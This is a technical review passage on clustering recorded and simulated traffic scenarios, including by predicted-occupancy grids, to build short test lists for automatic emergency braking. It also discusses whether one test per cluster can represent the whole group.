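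Each cluster contained a wide range of speeds. Watanabe and colleagues attribute this to the distance measure, which counts any difference in category as 1 but rarely gives a difference in speed a value close to that. If the speeds in a collection span 150 km/h, a difference of 30 km/h counts as 0.2, while the difference between a driver who braked and one who braked and steered counts as 1. For AEB, speed generally matters more than category, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. They propose giving speed more weight, or grouping by category first and then by speed.

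They also compared k-medoids with a bottom-up method, which produced five times as many clusters. The bottom-up method left rare events in small clusters of their own, whereas k-medoids put them in large ones. Based on the average silhouette width, the researchers considered the bottom-up method better suited to their data. Its eight largest clusters held 78% of the events. Both methods put many nearly identical events into different clusters, so some of the resulting tests would be close to duplicates.

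Kerber and colleagues compare whole motorway scenarios by the vehicles around the tested car. They divide its surroundings into eight slots, three ahead, three behind and one on each side, reaching 100 m forward and 50 m back. At each moment, a slot contributes

- the difference between the two vehicles' positions ÷ 95 m, if both scenarios have a vehicle there
- 0, if neither has one
- 1.5, if only one has

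The distance between two scenarios is the sum of the differences over all slots, averaged over five moments per second, and ranges from 0 to 12. If the car ahead is 30 m away in one scenario and 49 m away in the other, that slot adds 0.2. If only one scenario has a car behind on the right, that slot adds 1.5, because an extra vehicle changes the structure of the situation. Two scenarios less than 1 apart usually have the same structure.

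The measure works only for scenarios with the same number of vehicles at the same location, so the researchers grouped one such subset at a time. They used complete linkage and lowered the cutting height until the paths within each cluster looked alike when drawn on top of one another. They acknowledge that the measure ignores the tested car's own movement. If the vehicles keep the same spacing in two scenarios, the distance between those scenarios is 0, even if the vehicles travel at 80 km/h in one and 130 km/h in the other.

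More vehicles also mean more clusters. When Kerber and colleagues went from three vehicles to five, the average cluster's share of the scenarios fell from 1.89% to 0.72%, so the number of clusters rose from about 53 to about 139.

Scenarios rarely unfold at the same pace, and dynamic time warping allows for this. It matches the moments of two recordings in order but may match one moment in the first to several in the second. If x and y are the two series, the smallest possible total difference up to moments i and j is

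D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

If the gap to the car ahead is 40, 30 and 20 m in one recording and 40, 40, 30 and 20 m in another, the warped distance between the recordings is 0. They differ only in how long the gap stays at 40 m.

Hauer, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Clustering Traffic Scenarios Using Mental Models as Little as Possible* to find scenario types that experts might have overlooked. They recorded how far each car was from its eight neighbours, lengthwise and sideways, which gives 16 series per trip. They then described each trip by its warped distances to every trip in the set. With 346 trips, this gave 5,536 numbers per trip, which they compressed to 15 before running k-means.

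Before comparing two series, the researchers rescaled each one to the same average and spread, so that only the shape counted. A gap that shrinks steadily from 40 to 30 m then looks identical to one that shrinks from 12 to 2 m in the same time. If that takes 5 s, the time to collision (TTC) at the end is 15 s in the first case and 1 s in the second. Losing this difference is acceptable for discovering types, which was the purpose. To choose test values within a type, engineers would have to go back to the original recordings.

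The silhouette width gave Hauer and colleagues little help in choosing the number of groups. It was highest for two groups, which only separated cars in the left lane of the two-lane road from cars in the right. They then used the elbow method, which plots how similar the situations within each group are against the number of groups and picks the point after which adding groups improves the similarity only slightly. When they inspected the resulting groups by hand, they found that several often contained the same type of situation.

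Kruber, Wurst and Botsch (2018), in *An Unsupervised Random Forest Clustering Technique for Automatic Traffic Scenario Categorization*, let the data set the scale. A random forest is a large number of decision trees, each of which sends a situation through a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the closing speed exceeds 20 km/h, until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf. The trees learn to tell the real situations from random noise, so their leaves settle around regions where real situations gather. Similarity, or proximity, is a count:

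proximity = number of trees in which both situations end in the same leaf ÷ number of trees

distance = √(1 − proximity)

If two situations share a leaf in 150 of 200 trees, their proximity is 0.75 and their distance is 0.5. This method doesn't require anyone to choose how to weigh a difference in metres against a difference in kilometres per hour.

The researchers simulated traffic in and around Ingolstadt with drivers who sometimes broke the rules, and kept situations in which two vehicles collided or nearly did. They described each situation with ten features covering the speeds, the braking, the road and the angle between the vehicles. The algorithm separated most motorway situations from city ones without labels, but mainly because their speed limits and numbers of lanes differ. The researchers found groups of side collisions at crossings and roundabouts only after they clustered the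 city situations again. They suggest that tests on a single crossing with varied paths could cover all of these.

The method's drawback is that it needs a lot of memory, since the table of proximities grows with the square of the number of situations. For Kruber and colleagues' 22,519 situations, the table had 507 million entries.

A newer approach also learns how to describe a situation. Mütsch, Zipfl and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graphs*, represent a scenario as a graph. Its nodes are pieces of road and the road users at successive moments, and its links are relations such as "in front of" or "must yield to". A neural network turns each graph into a vector of 128 numbers. During training it receives two slightly altered copies of the same graph and learns to give them nearly the same vector. Scenarios with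 similar vectors count as similar, whatever their length or number of road users.

The researchers applied density-based clustering to city scenarios from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives. Many clusters matched recognisable manoeuvres, such as a left turn or a stop at a traffic light, but others had nothing obvious in common. One training method left 71% of the scenarios outside every cluster, and the other left 59%. The average silhouette widths, 0.38 and 0.58, cover only the scenarios inside clusters, which are the easier ones to group. Allowing much smaller clusters reduced the unassigned share to 37% at best, but produced 1,724 clusters.

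Mütsch and colleagues interpret the unassigned scenarios as normal driving without distinctive features. Leaving them out may be acceptable when the aim is to find crashes, but a test list without them would reveal few false activations. Adding a random sample of them to the list would be simple.

All of these measures compare what road users are doing or have done, whereas another family of methods compares what they may do next.

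### Smaller sets, and the systems run on them

Six of the studies end with the clusters:

| Study | Situations grouped | Clusters | How the researchers judged the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 973 rear-end crashes and near-crashes | 60 or 12 | Silhouette width and uniformity within clusters |
| Kerber and colleagues | Motorway lane-change scenarios with three vehicles | About 53 | By eye, from overlaid paths |
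| Hauer and colleagues | 346 trips on a two-lane and 414 on a three-lane carriageway | 57 and 78 | By hand, finding 38 and 67 distinct types |
| Kruber and colleagues | 22,519 simulated collisions and near-collisions | No fixed number | By eye, from a colour-coded table of proximities |
| Weber and colleagues | 369 encounters at one junction | 41 | 84% agreement with rule-based labels |
| Mütsch and colleagues | 25,000 city scenarios | 74 or 68 | Silhouette width, existing labels and inspection of samples |

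None of the six studies ran a driver-assistance system on the full collection or on the representatives. They show that the algorithms can produce a shorter list whose groups mostly make sense to people. Those groups may not make sense for a braking system, because two situations that look alike on a plot may lie on opposite sides of its trigger threshold.

Researchers often start with crash files because investigators have already described each case by a fixed set of features. Nitsche, Stütz and colleagues (2017), in *Pre-crash scenarios at road junctions*, applied k-medoids to 1,056 British junction crashes and obtained 13 clusters for T-junctions and six for crossroads. They then searched each cluster for features that often occur together, to describe its scenario in more detail. Perveen, Bastien and colleagues (2024), in *Deploying a machine learning algorithm (k-medoids) to reduce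 the multidimensional parameter space*, used the same algorithm on Britain's national accident data. They report that it revealed previously unknown scenarios with injuries in adverse conditions.

Two other studies did put a system through the shortened list. Cao, Xiao and colleagues, in *Typical Pre-Crash Scenarios Reconstruction for Two-Wheelers and Passenger Vehicles*, started from 216 serious crashes in China in which the front of a car struck a bicycle, an electric two-wheeler or a motorcycle. They described each by seven features, including the light, the manoeuvres and the car's speed, and used hierarchical clustering with average linkage. This gave nine groups, and the largest four held 191 of the crashes, or 88.4%. These became the test scenarios:

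| Share of crashes | Place and light | Car | Two-wheeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | Junction, daylight | Straight on, 40 to 63 km/h | Crossing |
| 20% | Straight road, lit at night | Straight on, 40 to 61 km/h | Straight on |
| 19% | Junction, daylight | Straight on, 46 to 64 km/h | Turning left |
| 12% | Junction, lit at night | Turning left, 20 to 37 km/h | Straight on |

The researchers varied the speeds in the four scenarios, which produced 33 simulated runs with an AEB system whose sensor had a 60° field of view. The system avoided the collisions on the straight road and those with a left-turning car. In the other two scenarios it reduced the speed of most impacts but avoided none. The four scenarios were enough to expose a weakness in the design. When the car drove at 50 km/h and the two-wheeler crossed at 30 km/h, the car hit it without slowing down, because the rider stayed outside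 the sensor's view until the crash. A 90° sensor helped with fast riders.

The four scenarios were not enough to represent the 216 crashes. The team built each scenario feature by feature from the values most typical of its group, instead of using a medoid. In the group with left-turning cars, the statistical test pointed to a two-wheeler turning right, which did not fit the rest of the scenario, so the researchers used the most frequent value instead. All four scenarios have a powered two-wheeler and either daylight or street lighting, but 37 of the 216 crashes involved a bicycle, and 31 happened at night on unlit roads, where a camera performs worst. The four largest groups contain 88.4% of the crashes, but this does not mean that the system would behave as it did in the tests in 88.4% of crashes.

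In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) began with 2,295 American records of crashes involving automated cars. Most of the reduction came before any clustering. They dropped the records without a readable description, which left 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both road users were going straight or turning, because their simulator could reproduce these easily.

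K-means clustering sorted the 235 records into 20 groups, to match a budget of 20 tests, using road type, movements, the presence of a work zone and a numerical summary of the written description. A language model, GPT-5.2, then wrote one simulated scenario for each cluster and altered details that the simulator could not reproduce. In 17 of the 20 scenarios, the road type, movements and presence or absence of a work zone all matched the cluster. The clusters preserved 11 of the 14 combinations of these features in the records, so three combinations got no test.

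The system under test was a simple rule that sets the car's speed by the gap ahead. Four of the 20 scenarios ended in a collision as first written, and all four contained a work zone, where the car often ran into the cones. In one of the four, the language model had added the work zone by mistake. The exercise exposed a clear fault in very few runs, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Work zones appeared in 4% of the records (9 of 235) and 20% of the tests (4 of 20), so a plain count of failures would greatly overstate how common they are. The weights from the clusters could correct this only if the generated tests still resembled the crashes they came from, but the language model also adjusted the settings of 16 scenarios to bring the vehicles closer together.

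Neither Cao and colleagues nor Parashar and Fan ran their system on the full collection, so we can't tell whether the full collection would have given the same result as the short list. Sander and Lubbe, and Schütt and colleagues, have studied that question directly. The comparison need not take much computing time. At 10 seconds each, all 216 Chinese crashes would take 36 minutes to simulate in real time. Most of the work is rebuilding each crash in the simulator, and the Chinese database already includes reconstruction files.

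## How are situations grouped by their predicted futures?

Two traffic scenes can look the same at one moment and then develop differently. Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) approaches a junction, and an oncoming car is 10 m from the junction at 30 km/h. If the oncoming driver can turn left into a side road, the cars' paths may cross within two seconds. If a no-entry sign closes the side road, the oncoming car will almost certainly drive past. The scenes are identical in position and speed, but AEB may have to brake in the first and should do nothing in the second.

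*Probability Estimation for Predicted-Occupancy Grids in Vehicle Safety Applications* (Nadarajan and Botsch, 2016) describes a way to represent what road users may do next. For predictions less than about a second ahead, they write, current speeds and accelerations are enough. Over longer periods, the outcome also depends on what drivers intend and how they react to each other. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) usually acts at a time-to-collision (TTC) of 1 to 2 s, when speeds and accelerations alone no longer predict the outcome well.

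### From hypotheses to a grid

A hypothesis is one possible future movement of a road user, with a probability. Nadarajan and Botsch form hypotheses at two levels. A main hypothesis is a manoeuvre, such as following the lane, changing lanes or turning right. Expert-written rules assign each manoeuvre a probability based on the movements of all road users, the road layout and the traffic rules. For example, a car that slows down before a junction gets a higher probability of turning. The probabilities of one road user's main hypotheses add up to 1.

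Each main hypothesis branches into many sub-hypotheses, because a driver can carry out the same manoeuvre faster or slower, or further to one side. The hardest possible braking (9 m/s²) and acceleration (4.5 m/s²) limit how far the vehicle can deviate from its expected position along the road. Nadarajan and Botsch assume a triangular distribution between these limits, so large deviations are less likely than small ones and the limits have probability zero. Sideways deviations follow the same pattern, limited by the road edges and a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s².

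For a car that follows its lane at a steady 36 km/h, the limits are:

| Time ahead | Expected distance | With full braking | With full acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 m | 3.9 m | 5.6 m |
| 1 s | 10 m | 5.5 m | 12.3 m |
| 2 s | 20 m | 5.6 m | 29 m |

The range of possible positions grows from less than 2 m for a prediction half a second ahead to more than 23 m for one two seconds ahead. The computer splits this range into steps and calculates a path for each one. For cars, it uses a vehicle model that works out the forces on all four tyres from the steering, accelerator and brake.

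The area around the junction is divided into cells half a metre wide. For each future moment, the computer checks which hypotheses place a road user in a cell, and adds up their probabilities:

p = min(1, Σ over all road users of the probabilities of the hypotheses that fill the cell)

If a car occupies a cell in hypotheses with a total probability of 0.3, and a cyclist occupies it in hypotheses with a total probability of 0.2, the cell gets 0.5. Sums above 1 are capped at 1, so totals of 0.7 and 0.6 give 1 instead of 1.3. Cells that belong to the road edges always get 1. The result is a predicted-occupancy grid (POG), with a separate grid for each future moment.

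### A faster way to compute the grids

Following every hypothesis takes too long for a computer in a moving car. Nadarajan and Botsch therefore trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to estimate the POG directly from the present scene. They describe that scene with an augmented occupancy grid, which has the same cells but stores five numbers in each: whether an object occupies the cell, and the object's speed, heading, forward acceleration, and sideways acceleration.

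Each forest estimates the value of one cell at one moment as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The area was 40 m by 40 m, divided into 80 by 80 cells, so each moment needed 6,400 forests. The three moments (0.5, 1 and 2 s) needed 19,200 in total.

All the data came from simulations of one junction on a curved road, with two cars and a bicycle. Nadarajan and Botsch varied the positions, speeds and accelerations to produce 972 starting scenes, trained the forests on 700 and tested them on the other 272. They compared each estimated grid with the one from the slow method:

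| Probability in the slow method's grid | Error at 0.5 s | Error at 1 s | Error at 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.25) | 0.109 | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Middle (0.5 or 0.75) | 0.294 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| High (1) | 0.232 | 0.317 | 0.107 |

The forests generally distinguished low, middle and high probabilities and were about five times faster. Their errors were largest for middle probabilities, which matter most for grouping because they mark the cells that a road user may or may not enter.

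The error values are hard to interpret because the text describes an error over all non-empty cells, but the printed formula divides by the number of cells that are empty in one grid and not in the other. The values are therefore not average errors per cell. The slow method's grids also served as the correct answers, so the test measures how well the forests copy the experts' rules, not how often real drivers do what the rules predict.

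For choosing tests, the slow method would be good enough, because nobody needs to sort a collection of recordings in real time.

### Three scenes and four cells

In one paragraph of their 2016 paper, Nadarajan and Botsch propose clustering scenes by their predicted occupancy grids (POGs), so that the groups reflect what may happen next. One augmented occupancy grid could then represent all the scenes in a cluster. They do not specify a distance measure or clustering algorithm, and they did not test the idea.

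The scenes at the start of this section show how it could work. Scene A has the open side road and scene B the no-entry sign. In scene C the side road is open, but the oncoming car is 5 m from the junction at 20 km/h. The probabilities are invented:

| Scene | Oncoming car | Straight on | Turns left | Turns right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 km/h, side road open | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 30 km/h, side road closed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
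| C | 20 km/h, side road open | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Suppose that in every manoeuvre there is also a 20% chance that the driver brakes and is still short of the junction after two seconds. The probability that the oncoming car in scene A is then in the tested car's lane is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. With four cells, each large enough for a car, the grids for two seconds ahead are:

| Scene | Short of the junction | Tested car's lane | Straight ahead | Side road on the right |
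|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

A simple distance between two grids is the sum of their cell-by-cell differences. It is 0.16 between A and C, 0.64 between A and B, and 0.80 between B and C. With two groups, A and C belong together and B is alone. Grouping by present position and speed would instead put A and B together, because they are identical in both and C differs from them.

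For AEB, grouping by predicted futures is more useful because it separates scenes in which the oncoming car may cross the tested car's path from those in which it cannot. An engineer could get the same result by adding the no-entry sign to the present features, but would have to think of it beforehand. Experts need the same foresight when they write the probability rules for POGs. The advantage of POGs is that they combine the effects of signs, lane markings, speeds and accelerations in one unit, the probability that a cell is occupied, so nobody has to decide how much a no-entry sign should count relative to a difference in speed.

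An augmented occupancy grid describes only the starting moment. To turn it into a concrete scenario that a simulator can run, the engineer has to decide what the oncoming car does. If it turns left from scene A, the run tests for missed braking, and if it drives straight on, the run tests for false activation. One starting scene can therefore supply both kinds of test, but there are then more runs than clusters.

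### Where the distances can mislead

The grouping depends on the experts' probabilities. If another expert gave the car in scene A only a 10% chance of turning left and an 80% chance of driving straight on, the distance from A to B would fall to 0.16 and the distance from A to C would rise to 0.64, so A would join B. The grouping changes at a probability of 25%, and without traffic data it is hard to tell whether the true probability is above or below that.

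The triangular distribution is also assumed for convenience rather than measured. If it peaks at the expected position, the car at a steady 36 km/h has a 3% chance of braking at 7 m/s² or more over the next second. At that rate, a driver would make an emergency stop about every 30 seconds. Engineers could correct such figures by checking in recorded traffic how often drivers in similar scenes turned or braked.

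Main hypotheses leave out abnormal driving, such as leaving the road. This is a serious omission for a test list, because many of the situations AEB is designed for begin with someone doing something abnormal. Adding the missing manoeuvres would not be enough, because a distance based on probabilities gives rare futures little weight, however dangerous they are. For example, a 0.1% chance of a driver drifting into the oncoming lane would change the distance between two scenes by at most 0.002, which would hardly affect the clustering.

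Nadarajan and Botsch propose a measure of criticality, or how dangerous a scene is. For each cell, they multiply the probability that the tested car will occupy it by the probability that someone else will, and take the highest product. If the tested car is in its own lane with a probability of 0.9, scene A scores 0.29, scene B zero and scene C 0.36. The score could help an engineer pick the more dangerous scene in a group. But a 0.1% chance of drifting would still score no more than 0.001, so abnormal driving needs separate tests.

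Adding the probabilities of different road users causes another problem. Suppose two cars approach a narrow gap between parked vehicles from opposite sides, and each has a 50% chance of being in the gap two seconds later. The formula gives the gap an occupancy probability of 1. This is correct if the drivers take turns, because exactly one of them is then in the gap. If they either both go or both wait, the gap is empty half the time and they collide head-on the other half. If they decide independently, the correct value is 0.75. All three scenes have the same POG and would end up in the same cluster, although some are much more dangerous than others.

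Comparing grids cell by cell also exaggerates small shifts. A car 2 m wide and 4.5 m long covers 36 cells. If its predicted position is certain, moving it half a metre sideways changes 18 cells, and moving it either 2 m or 20 m changes 72. For a pedestrian who fills one cell, a shift of half a metre changes as many cells as a shift to the other side of the street. The effect is weaker at longer horizons, because the probabilities spread out and overlap.

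Researchers who predict occupancy grids know this weakness. *Predicting Future Spatiotemporal Occupancy Grids with Semantics for Autonomous Driving* (2023) scores its predictions both cell by cell and with a measure called image similarity, which reflects how well the structure of the scene survives. *Social Occlusion Inference with Vectorized Representation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the formula for two grids M₁ and M₂:

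ψ = Σₐ [d(M₁, M₂, a) + d(M₂, M₁, a)]

Here a is a class of cell, occupied or free, and d(M₁, M₂, a) is the average distance, in cells, from each cell of that class in M₁ to the nearest cell of the same class in M₂. For the pedestrian, the measure keeps growing with the shift, from about 2 at half a metre to about 40 at 10 m.

However, image similarity requires each cell to be either occupied or free. With a cut-off at 0.5, scenes A and C have no occupied cells, so the possible left turn disappears from both. A suitable measure for POGs would have to tolerate small shifts and use the probabilities directly.

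A measure that tolerates small differences in position could group a dangerous situation with a harmless one, because half a metre sideways can decide whether a pedestrian is in the car's path or still on the kerb. Engineers would therefore want the measure to be strict near the tested car's path and lenient elsewhere, and they would have to choose how strict.

### What became of the proposal

In *Predicted-occupancy grids for vehicle safety applications* (2017), Nadarajan, Botsch and Sardina added a step that sorts scenes before any prediction. A program first recognises the type of road, such as a left-hand bend or a three-way junction, and then the road users that could come close to the tested car. Each type of scene would get its own forests. To recognise the road, the program allows each cell of the picture to match a cell slightly to one side. It identified the correct road type, out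 of nine, in 93.4% of test cases. A distance between POGs would need this kind of tolerance to small shifts, but the researchers used it only for the shape of the road.

They also shortened the description of the present scene with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. It reduced the augmented occupancy grid from 32,000 numbers to 500. On 900 test scenes at a three-way junction, the errors at two seconds halved for low and middle probabilities and fell by about a quarter for high ones. Part of this gain may come from the error formula, which is unchanged since 2016. These forests can output any value between 0 and 1, and many tiny values in empty cells would increase the formula's denominator and so reduce the error.

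The researchers then checked the predictions with real cars on a test track, using harmless scenarios. In the one they show, the cars were in the areas with a high predicted probability after two seconds. But a single run is not enough to check whether a probability of 0.4 is right. That would take many runs from similar starting points, with drivers free to choose where to go.

In *Machine Learning Architectures for the Estimation of Predicted Occupancy Grids* (2018), the same three researchers compared three ways to estimate the grids one second ahead. They simulated 33,280 scenes at a four-way junction. In some of these, one arm was closed by a no-entry rule, as in scene B. The errors on 9,000 test scenes were:

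| Method | Low probabilities | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed scene, one forest per cell (6,400 forests) | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| Compressed scene and compressed POG (2,000 forests) | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| A single neural network | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.078 |

The more accurate a method was, the more computing it needed. The version with the compressed POG would be interesting for clustering because it reduces each predicted future from 6,400 numbers to 2,000. The researchers did not try comparing scenes by these shorter descriptions.

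They also rebuilt ten crossing scenes from YouTube videos of crashes between cars and bicycles, and the errors were almost as low as in the simulations. The correct answers again came from the rule-based method, starting from the first moment of each rebuilt scene, rather than from what the drivers and cyclists in the videos did. The test therefore shows that the networks can copy the rules for scenes outside the training data, but it does not support the paper's conclusion that the algorithms can predict how road users will behave.

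According to the 2018 paper, software-in-the-loop (SiL) tests, hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) tests and test drives are insufficient for increasingly complex systems. The paper again proposes clustering by POGs, but leaves it to future work. According to Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt's project page, *Efficient Design and Validation of Vehicle Safety Systems*, POGs also help to construct representative test scenarios, and similarity measures based on them play a crucial role. The page gives no clusters, distances or number of tests saved.

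### Grids of the past instead of the future

Botsch later worked on *Traffic Scenario Clustering by Iterative Optimisation of Self-Supervised Networks* (Balasubramanian, Wurst and colleagues, 2021), which did cluster sequences of occupancy grids but used no predictions. Each scenario consisted of four grids, half a second apart, and ended when the situation became interesting, defined as the moment when the tested car was less than 4 s of driving time behind the vehicle ahead. The grids therefore show how the situation arose.

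The researchers first trained a neural network to put four shuffled grids back into the right order. There are 24 possible orders, and the network has to learn how vehicles move to find the right one. They then trained it on motorway scenarios with known types, such as a car cutting in from the left, and finally used it to sort unlabelled scenarios of other types. They measured the similarity of two scenarios by how far both follow the same path through the trees of a random forest, building on *Unsupervised and Supervised Learning with the Random Forest Algorithm* (Kruber, Wurst and colleagues, 2020).

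The test used 4,480 scenarios from drone recordings, with four known types and three unknown ones. The method put 81% of the unknown scenarios into the right group, compared with 39% for k-means. This share fell to 54% without the ordering exercise and to 57% without the labelled types. The researchers gave the algorithm the number of unknown types. When it had to estimate that number, it found four instead of three.

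These results show that occupancy grids contain enough information to recognise manoeuvres, but they give little evidence of whether two scenarios of the same type will continue in the same way. The maps that Weber and colleagues clustered for the Aachen junction have the same limit, since they record what the vehicles did but not what else they might have done.

### Simulating many futures

*Scene-Extrapolation*, the study that ran 385 simulations per scene, uses simulated drivers instead of the experts' probabilities. Each run lasts three seconds. The road users react to one another, which avoids the problem of the narrow gap, and some behave abnormally. In one of the six behaviour models, the driver brakes abruptly at 5 m/s², and in another, the driver keeps the initial speed whatever happens.

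For every run, the researchers calculated measures of criticality, such as the smallest distance and the time-to-collision, so each scene has a distribution of values instead of one. They compared a roundabout with a motorway entrance and found that the recorded outcome could lie anywhere within the simulated range. The recorded outcome is therefore a poor guide to what else might have happened, which is a good argument for grouping scenes by their predicted futures.

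The distributions do not show how likely each future is in real traffic, because the researchers assigned the six models at random with equal probability. With equal probabilities, at least one of the 11 road users in an average scene would brake abruptly in 87% of the runs. A learned model also drove off the road in some runs and did not return. Criticality alone also does not distinguish types of situation. Cars at a motorway entrance drive side by side in different lanes, so the entrance scored as more critical than the roundabout on the distance measure, although human drivers would not consider driving side by side dangerous.

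The researchers suggest that the distributions could serve as a fingerprint for grouping scenes, but they left this to future work. Their earlier paper, *Fingerprint of a Traffic Scene* (2022), made a similar suggestion for criticality measured without simulated futures. The computing time would be manageable. A run takes half a second on average, so the 385 runs for one scene take just over three minutes. A collection of 25,000 scenes would take 56 days on one computer or half a day on a hundred.

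### Learned predictions

Newer networks learn the possible futures from recorded drives, so experts don't have to set probabilities. *Self-supervised Multi-future Occupancy Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Lange, Itkina and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that compresses laser-scanner occupancy grids into short codes, predicts how the codes will change, and turns them back into grids. By drawing random samples, the network produces several different futures for the whole scene in real time. It needs no labels, so it can learn from any recorded drive.

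Each sample shows all road users together, so samples of the narrow gap could distinguish one car in it every time from two cars half the time. A POG gives 1 in both cases. *SceneMotion* (2024) also forecasts joint movements, for eight road users at a time. It groups their future positions in space and time to measure how strongly they interact. Neither study groups scenes to choose tests.

Learned predictions match ordinary traffic more closely than expert rules do, but a network trained on ordinary traffic has few examples of abnormal driving to learn from, so the objection about rare futures also applies to it.

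Clustering can also use the network's internal description of a scene instead of the predicted grids. In *Hybrid Machine Learning Model with a Constrained Action Space for Trajectory Prediction* (2025), an encoder turns the map and each road user's past movements into lists of numbers. Further layers combine these lists into a description that captures how the road users affect one another, and the network calculates their future movements from it. The network tends to predict similar futures for scenes with similar descriptions.

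What counts as similar depends on what the network learned to do. Mütsch and colleagues trained theirs to recognise altered copies of the same scenario, so it had no reason to separate scenes by how they might continue. Five more recent works use other training goals, and none of them uses the result to shorten a list of tests:

- *Reliable Trajectory Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification with Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2024) assigns each observed scene to one of a set of clusters inside the predictor. If a new scene resembles known ones, the prediction is more certain.
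- *RealDrive* (2025) takes its descriptions from a network that plans the car's own path, and uses them to find similar past scenes that help with planning.
- *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) trains a network both to rebuild a scene and to forecast it. The purpose is to estimate whether a predictor trained on one collection of recordings will work on another.
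- *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) looks for the recorded scenes most similar to a simulated one, to judge how realistic the simulation is.
- *AXE* (2026), a technical report on the driving competition in the AlpaSim simulator, uses descriptions of video clips to choose new training material.

*Unveiling Transferability* comes closest to the 2016 idea, because its descriptions must contain the information needed to forecast the scene. *RealDrive* argues that earlier similarity measures focus on how road users interact with one another, whereas a driving system needs to know what is relevant to its own decisions. By this reasoning, which matters for AEB, two cars that nearly collide in the next street should not affect which cluster a scene belongs to.

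These descriptions are lists of numbers from inside a network, which makes them harder to check than a POG. An engineer who doubts that scenes A and C belong together can see in the POG's grid that the oncoming car may enter the tested car's lane in both, but cannot find such a reason in the numbers. *AXE* therefore compares scenes by eye. Neighbouring clips had similar bends, road layouts and numbers of objects, and distant ones showed quite different situations. The clips also formed visible groups by steering and by changes of speed. As with the earlier clusterings that researchers judged by eye, this comparison does not show how a braking system would behave.

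Unlike the other methods, *AXE* also bases its selection on scenes in which the driving software has already failed. It adds new clips close to these failures to the training data. A test team could use the same distances to look for more failures near a known one, but it would find few new kinds of failure, because those may lie far from the known ones.

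## When can one test stand for a whole cluster?

Engineers may group situations by recorded movements or by predicted-occupancy grids, but either way they usually run one test per cluster and apply its result to the other members. This is justified only if the system passes in every situation in the cluster or fails in every one.

Suppose a cluster contains cars approaching a stationary vehicle at 60 to 80 km/h, and the engineer tests its medoid at 70 km/h. A system that can stop in time from speeds up to 72 km/h passes, although it would crash in every situation above 72. A system that can stop from 90 km/h also passes, and in its case the result is right for the whole cluster. Whether one test is enough therefore depends on the system as well as the traffic, so the engineer cannot determine it from the distances between situations alone.

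Software testers faced this problem decades ago. In partition testing, they divide a program's possible inputs into groups and try one or a few from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a group homogeneous if the program succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. They add that this ideal is of little practical help, because a tester who knows enough to be sure that a group is homogeneous already knows how the program handles every member and doesn't need the test. After a failure in use, testers can always redraw the groups to give the failing input its own, which Hamlet and Taylor compare to painting the target around the arrow.

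### An experiment with 1,237 junction crashes

Sander and Lubbe (2018), in *The potential of clustering methods to define intersection test scenarios*, checked whether clusters of real crashes meet this condition. Euro NCAP had announced that its ratings would include junction tests from 2020 but had not defined them, and they wanted to know whether a few scenarios could represent the recorded crashes. They used 784 German crashes in which two cars drove straight across each other's path and 453 in which a car turned left in front of an oncoming one. All came from an in-depth study whose teams collect evidence at the scene so that experts can reconstruct how the cars moved before impact.

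They clustered each crash type with hierarchical clustering, k-medoids and latent class clustering. For the first two, they used the silhouette width to choose the number of clusters. Latent class clustering assumes that the crashes come from a mixture of several probability distributions and estimates which distribution each crash belongs to. They also repeated the clustering with different sets of variables. The medoids became the test scenarios, weighted by how often such crashes occur.

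They then simulated the crashes again with automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the cars. The simulated system braked once it calculated that neither driver could still avoid the collision by braking or steering within set limits. This showed which crashes the system would have avoided, so the researchers could compare each medoid with the rest of its cluster.

With every set of variables, the clusters mixed crashes that the system avoided with crashes that it did not, and the medoids' outcomes did not predict the most common outcomes in their clusters. None of the clusters reached an average silhouette width of 0.7, the usual threshold for a strong structure. The number of clusters also changed substantially with the choice of variables. Giving categorical variables more weight than measured quantities such as speed made the clusters more stable, but their outcomes remained mixed.

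In his doctoral thesis, *Predicting Safety Benefits of Automated Emergency Braking at Intersections* (2018), Sander explains that small changes in a scenario were enough to turn the braking system's success into failure. No single variable decided the outcome, though speed came closest. In an earlier simulation of 384 left-turn crashes, the system rarely prevented the collision if the turning car was faster than 40 km/h or the oncoming car was faster than 60 km/h. Below those speeds, Sander could not identify a direct influence of any other variable.

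In a later study of 792 crossing crashes, a similar simulated system avoided about 80%. Suppose ten clusters of equal size had no connection with whether the system avoided a crash. By a rough calculation, testing one crash from each cluster would result in exactly eight avoided crashes only 30% of the time. All ten would be avoided 11% of the time, and six or fewer 12% of the time, so two carmakers with equally good systems could get very different results.

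Part of the mixing arises because the outcome has only two values, collision or no collision. A car that stops 10 cm short of another and one that touches it at 3 km/h get opposite results, although they behaved almost identically. Sander concluded that a yes or no does not reflect how similar two scenarios are, and his next study also calculated the severity of the remaining impacts. Grouping would probably look more successful if the outcome were measured by impact speed. But the US standard requires the car to stop without touching the target, so those 10 cm matter in an official test.

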